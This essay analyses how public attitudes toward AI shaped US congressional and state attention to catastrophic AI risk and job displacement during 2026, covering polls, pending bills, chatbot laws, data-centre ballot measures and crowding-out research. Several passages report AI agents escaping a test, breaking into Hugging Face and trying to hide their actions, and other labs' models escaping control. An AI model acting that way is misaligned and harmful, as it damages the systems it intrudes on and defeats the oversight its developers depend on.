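The survey has several weaknesses. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, who may have been working on AI without discussing it in public. The scores are noisy, and nobody checked them all by hand. As one reader pointed out, a politician can also express alarm about AI and still vote against every bill on it. Without an earlier survey that used the same method, we can't tell whether 21 was an increase or a decline. The figure is best treated as a rough baseline for the rest of the year.

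Three of the members of Congress most concerned with AI safety have technical training. Representative Bill Foster is a physicist who first programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Their interest seems unlikely to depend on how the public feels about AI, but they would need many more votes to pass a bill.

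### Software flaws and a break-in

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser. Thirty-five House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director about the model on May 13 (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Only five had been on the January list.

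Most of the letter is about how to report and repair software flaws, which is a concern for anyone with a bank account, so it doesn't show that 30 more members had started to fear a catastrophe. But the members also asked for a way to detect sudden jumps in AI's ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to carry out AI research. They wanted plans for responding to the theft of a powerful model, and they gave CAISI a large part in the work.

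They wrote that agencies must be ready for such jumps "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". A crash in AI shares would do little to weaken this argument because it is based on something a model has already done, whereas Leicht's specialists had asked politicians to believe a forecast.

A day later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control. In the same letter, he insisted that America must be first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). Politicians who pay attention to the risk evidently don't always want less of the AI development that causes it.

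In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), campaigners called the break-in a historic turning point and asked for a congressional investigation. In August, as Common Dreams reported, Senator Sanders pointed out that Anthropic and Meta had since found that their own models had also escaped their control.

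The agents were not a product that anyone could buy. Leicht had suggested that a crash might have one benefit if it separated AI policy from product news, since some of the worst risks come from models that companies use only internally. The break-in began to separate the two without a crash.

### September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats, but a few Republicans joined them.

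Sanders announced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. Lieu promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" so that a person could shut them down. Both men had been on the January list.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on the testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also planned a Senate inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in. A separate group of senators was negotiating a safety bill, and people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main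 reason for it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Congressional leaders were much less alarmed. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

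Some Democrats were sceptical too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is the loss of credibility that Leicht feared, but it happened without a crash, while AI was improving quickly. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, so that other committees' staff would not have to study the subject.

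State legislators had moved faster, and that month California's governor signed two laws on independent checks of AI. According to LaCasse, one requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. The other requires a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Officials will have to meet both deadlines even if voters have stopped thinking about AI by then.

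The campaign for federal rules had also broadened. Leicht had thought safety policy lacked a political home on either the left or the right. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate that asked for binding safety standards and described the risks as catastrophic and possibly existential (ARI, 2026). The signatories included AI safety organisations, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Groups with other work and other donors can keep raising an issue after the specialists lose their standing, though they may also find it easier to drop.

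### What voters feared

In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, about two thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump's voters. Seventeen percent of all respondents were "almost certain" that AI could do so, and 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent.

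These answers are hard to turn into a probability, since "moderate" may mean a 5% chance to one person and 40% to another. The word "could" also makes it easier to agree. Politico published its results about a week after Coxon's post, so many respondents had probably just heard similar warnings.

Still, only 26% of respondents to the poll thought that AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt, which suggests that only a minority regard such warnings as hype. Respondents were more divided about what to do. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in its development, as did 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters.

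Other pollsters found similar concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

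Most voters who thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct did not consider it a top issue, at least before the break-in. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% did both, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

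We can use these figures to check whether the fear made AI more salient:

- Among voters who expected extinction, about 2 / 27 ≈ 7% named AI as a top issue.
- Among the others, about (6 − 2) / (100 − 27) ≈ 5% did.

The two groups are practically the same, given how rounded these figures are. Someone may tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity but vote based on grocery prices, because she doesn't fully believe it or thinks no candidate can do anything about it. Either way, members of Congress had little reason to fear losing such voters over AI in June, so the May letter was probably not a response to electoral pressure over extinction.

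The issue may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If this gap keeps growing, it could become harder to find the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate, even if average public concern rises.

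### The bills pending in December

By December three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement for developers |
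|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |

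The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills. Developers would have to let the government test a model before using it, even internally, which would cover agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and require people to oversee the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It was the only bill with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

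Trahan, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who had all signed the May letter about software flaws, were among the sponsors of much broader bills by the end of the year. They may already have been moving toward broader legislation, particularly Beyer, who had been on the January list.

The Trump administration was also giving frontier AI more attention than the president's remark about a hoax suggests. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of the administration's existing practice of deciding whether companies could release their models.

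### What drove the rise in attention

Public enthusiasm for AI hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026, so it can't explain the rise in policy attention to catastrophic risk. Over roughly the same period, Congress went from having a few scattered members who believed in AGI to having three detailed bills.

Demonstrated AI capability probably first drew policymakers' attention to catastrophic risk. The 35 members cited Mythos in May, two months before the break-in and four months before Coxon's resignation. The break-in then led to Hawley's inquiry and gave senators an example of what they meant by loss of control. The timing supports the politicians' stated reasons, though such reasons are not always the real ones.

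The largest surge, however, came within days of a resignation. Congress is usually away for most of August, which may explain part of the delay after July. Coxon's warning also seems to have mattered more because of the incidents that preceded it. In 2024, several OpenAI researchers left with public warnings, and former employees of AI companies testified to senators that September, also just before an election, but no comparable rush to legislate followed. By 2026 AI was more capable and more widely used, so the incidents may not account for the whole difference, but they made the same kind of warning much harder to dismiss.

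Chatham House, a British think tank, argues from case studies that how people describe a crisis helps determine whether it leads to better governance. People may see it as an isolated failure or as a sign of a larger threat. Hawley called OpenAI's test reckless, which suggests that a more careful company would have avoided the problem. Sanders treated the break-in as evidence that the whole industry was losing control. Employees who said in September that they feared for humanity strengthened Sanders's interpretation.

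The elections also played a part. In September many Democrats were already saying they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won, and the December bills appeared after they had won both houses. Some of those bills may have been written more to prepare for the majority than to respond to any incident. The industry was also not uniformly opposed. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, although a company can support regulation in general and still fight a particular licence.

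The rise in attention to AI's dangers is consistent with premise 1, since people also came to see AI as more powerful over the same period. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if people came to think that AI was weak.

### How a fall in enthusiasm would affect catastrophic risk

Disappointment with AI would still reduce attention to catastrophic risk the most, but the size of the drop would depend on whether AI kept improving. If shares crashed while models got better, Leicht's specialists would lose some of their influence. Politicians could still point to Mythos and to the break-in, and further incidents would probably follow. CAISI would keep testing models, and California's deadlines would still apply. Premise 3 is therefore false for this kind of crash, although it was closer to true when Leicht wrote. Attention would fall, but probably not to its January 2026 level.

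If AI progress itself stalled, there would be fewer new demonstrations, and more people would decide that the warnings had been a marketing stunt. Premise 3 would then be nearly true for anything that requires a new law. The three federal bills would be most vulnerable, because a proposal has no staff or deadlines to keep it going. Legislators might be right to give the subject less time, but Piper's argument would still be a good reason to keep the institutes open.

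Hostility to AI should increase attention to catastrophic risk, as it appears to have done in 2026. People who resent AI for other reasons are more willing to believe that it is dangerous, and consumer and family groups have already joined the campaign for binding standards. But attention to catastrophic risk could grow less than public anger does. When House leaders finally scheduled a vote in September, it was on data centres rather than catastrophic risk. If concern grows mostly among liberals, the bills could also fail to win enough Republican votes or the president's signature.

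Loss of public interest might matter less for AI than for other issues, because so few voters ranked AI highly in the first place. Specialists, security agencies and members of Congress such as Foster paid attention to advanced AI before the public worried much about it, and would probably continue. Premise 3 is false for monitoring but closer to true for costly legislation such as a licensing system, whose sponsors need voters who care. Even a law passed in time could leave its regulator short of money if legislators lost interest before it took effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if Congress enacted it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

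## Whether AI issues compete with one another for attention

If Americans become more hostile to AI, policymakers will probably pay more attention to its harms, but they will have many to choose from. Crowding out occurs when attention to one issue reduces attention to another. For example, a legislature that spends its session on chatbots and electricity bills may have little time left for displaced workers or the testing of advanced models. The opposite is spillover, in which concern about one AI harm raises concern about others. A parent who reads that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice may start to wonder what else AI companies have failed to test.

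An issue's share of policy attention can fall even as legislators spend more time on it. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 30 of them on job displacement. Public hostility toward AI then raises the total to 180 hours, 36 of them on job displacement. The issue's share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but legislators spend six more hours on it. They would spend less time on it only if its share fell below about 17% (30/180).

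### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

Since 2023, many critics have argued that talk of an AI catastrophe takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) finds versions of this view in a *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said something similar, although Meta had its own reasons to oppose regulation of advanced models.

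Some arguments about which AI issues deserve attention concern work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) objects to safety research that deals only with catastrophes, and adds that economic damage could build up into one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists labour displacement among the harms that need governing immediately and dismisses existential risk as speculation, partly on the grounds that no AI system had yet strategically pursued goals of its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has considerably weakened that reason.

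Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
   - It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
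2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the policy debates of many industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. AI companies must also deal with present harms that damage their brands. Google, for instance, withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect from the fourth effect.

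The second premise assumes that attention is zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might think this useless.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The evidence on politicians is also dated. Newsom signed a law on frontier models in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 much of Congress was talking about extinction. The fourth effect is therefore more plausible now than when they wrote the paper. But Newsom also signed rules for companion chatbots within weeks of the frontier law, so attention to one did not stop him from acting on the other.

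### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

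One group in each experiment read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

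The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

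Only the two changes in Study 1 and the +0.25 in Study 3 are statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously, and in Study 1 they made people take them more seriously.

Only the −0.42 result favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Working back from the third study's *p*-value of 0.45 gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in impact, so any fall was probably small for a ten-point scale.

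Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study could give every harm a high rating, so they didn't have to choose among them. The control group read no headlines, whereas in a real newspaper an article about extinction might replace one about layoffs. The study also treated immediate harms as a single category, so concern about jobs in particular could have moved differently. Even if talk of catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about jobs, talk of jobs could still reduce concern about catastrophe.

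### What people searched for in 2023

Google searches are closer to a measure of attention, because someone who spends her evening reading about one subject has less time to read about another. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of searches that Grunewald published in 2023, a few months after the open letter and the statement on extinction. Grunewald asked whether searches for existential risk had reduced searches for 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and people and organisations that work on AI's present harms. The model amounts to

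*H* = *a* + *b* × *X* + *c* × *A* + *u*

where *H* is interest in one of these topics, *X* interest in existential risk, *A* interest in AI generally and *u* everything else that affects *H*. If *b* is negative, existential risk crowded the topic out.

This works only if the other influences on *H* are unrelated to the other influences on *X*, and they could easily be related. Students who write essays about AI in term time might search for both existential risk and algorithmic bias, and the shared rise in searches would appear in the model as an effect of one subject on the other. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was not accurate and called the evidence weak.

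When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was about 0.3 standard deviations lower (95% interval −0.44 to −0.10), the clearest negative result. However, most people who search for "copyright" are probably not thinking about AI. Interest in "AI ethics" was also slightly lower, by 0.1 standard deviations. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, both critical of the AI industry, was higher by 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. The other ten results were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

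These figures show no sign of large-scale crowding out, but they describe one unusual year, and none of the 14 topics was job displacement. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risk was a small part of reporting on AI's risks, well behind risks to society and to legal rights. It therefore can't have displaced much of the other coverage.

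### Why a legislature may behave differently

People can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a committee has limited time to hear from both safety researchers and laid-off clerks. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore don't settle how institutions set their agendas and spend their money, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential agendas for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

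Research on other issues supports the distinction between worry and attention. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on the COVID-19 pandemic that found much stronger evidence for finite attention than for finite worry. As people gave more attention to the pandemic, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic directly affected.

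Kalashi and colleagues found a similar pattern on the social network Bluesky after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in February 2026. They analysed 645.5 million reposts from the months before and after. Attention to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict tended to rise along with attention to the new war, while other political topics and non-political subjects lost share. Nearly half of the users who had focused on the war in Ukraine shifted their focus to Iran. Closely related issues seem to gain attention together, at the expense of more distant ones.

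Job displacement and catastrophic risk involve the same companies and technology, so attention to both might rise together. Events in Congress in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with this. Senator Kelly introduced his bill to help workers while members were reacting to Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, and Senator Wyden's plan followed a few weeks later. If attention to catastrophic risk crowded out attention to jobs, we would most expect to see it then.

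But a senator can introduce a bill with almost no effect on anyone else's bill. Bills on unemployment benefits and on testing AI models also tend to go to different committees, so they hardly compete until both need a floor vote. Floor time is much scarcer, and the AI bill that House leaders scheduled for a vote in September was about data centres. Crowding out is therefore more likely to affect which bills pass than which ones members talk about.

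Advocates also compete for legislators' time, though they can help each other. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument. He thought safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, dealt with dangerous models as well as bias, fraud and job displacement.

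Harms may also compete for attention with AI's benefits. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. The committees emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and their discussion of risks was often brief and unspecific. If the public became more hostile to AI, such committees might well write more about harms and less about benefits, and job displacement and catastrophic risk could both gain attention.

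### Which harms move people to act

Supporters of spillover hope that public anger about familiar harms will produce laws that also protect against catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 people saw messages on six themes, three per theme. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least persuasive of four messages. This method required people to choose between messages, which the ratings in the headline experiments did not.

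Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Both of these last two themes are catastrophic risks, but the difference in their scores suggests that people respond better to a specific catastrophe than to extinction in general.

A message with a low score may still have had an effect, because the score shows only that people found other messages more persuasive. Respondents were also predicting what would make them act, which is easier than acting. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The tests were done before the events of 2026, which may have made existential risk seem less abstract.

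Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, recommend starting with harms that people already recognise. A scandal over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. An office that learned to audit chatbots could later audit a model that might help someone build a weapon. They admit that legislators might stop at superficial measures such as age limits.

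### Chatbot laws as a test of spillover

The states have since tried something like this. Brennen counted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, from more than 100 bills, compared with two in all of 2025. Eight of the 14 states had Republican governors and legislatures and six had Democratic ones. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower count that includes the two earlier laws. The laws it covers typically require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to users in crisis, and not pass the chatbot off as a licensed professional. In October New York went further and banned certain chatbot behaviour with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

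So far this looks more like the superficial outcome than spillover. A company could meet all the typical requirements without checking whether its model can help someone make a virus. Connecticut and California are partial exceptions. Connecticut passed both a companion chatbot law and protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, and in July California was considering a bill to require risk assessments before companies release companion chatbots.

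The chatbot laws might have crowded out other AI laws. By July 1, 2026, states had passed 109 AI laws, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Excluding chatbot laws, the total fell from at least 119 to 95, about a fifth. But fewer legislatures met in 2026, and President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted child safety and data centre infrastructure. Legislators therefore had a reason to choose these subjects even if they had time for others. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention without the order.

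Companies influenced the choice too. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write the safety rules to exempt some of their main products. A wave of chatbot laws therefore reflects company influence as well as public anger. A company that expects some regulation may prefer a narrow law about companions to a broad one about its most capable models.

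### Where hostile voters sent attention

Data centres provide the clearest evidence of where public hostility to AI is directed, because residents could vote on them directly. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

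The places that held these votes were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if some residents are already upset. But dislike of data centres extended beyond these places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, made data centres central to his campaign.

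Voters' stated objections had little to do with lost jobs or catastrophe. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, a rule that could also apply to a large factory. Some people who fear AI itself probably voted for these measures because no other question on the ballot let them object to it, but the results can't show how many.

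Winning candidates in Texas also made promises about data centres. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both could keep these promises in full without helping displaced workers or testing AI models.

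About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If 80% gave each answer, at least 60% must have given both, so most people do not regard the two as alternatives. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties supported both protections, although Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

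Unlike the people polled, politicians have to choose between AI issues. Limits on data centres and rules to protect children from chatbots are much easier to pass than a tax on AI companies or a power to block new models. As public hostility to AI grows, politicians will probably turn to the easier subjects first, so job displacement and catastrophic risk could easily get a smaller share of the attention to AI.

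Data centres have probably already drawn attention away from job displacement and catastrophic risk in local politics, and perhaps in the states, but this matters less than it might seem. A town council can neither extend unemployment insurance nor inspect a model in San Francisco, so the time it spends on data centres would not have gone to either purpose. In parliaments, work's share of speeches about AI has risen, and members of Congress introduced more detailed bills on both dangers in 2026 than before. At the national level, hostility to AI has therefore coincided with more attention to both, whatever happened to their shares of attention elsewhere.

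Other AI issues could crowd out job displacement and catastrophic risk in Congress in 2027. A new majority with a few weeks of floor time for AI might pass bills on electricity costs and children's chatbots, which are popular and fairly inexpensive. Members could then tell angry voters that they had acted on AI, while the bills on displaced workers and frontier models would remain in committee despite having many sponsors and hearings.
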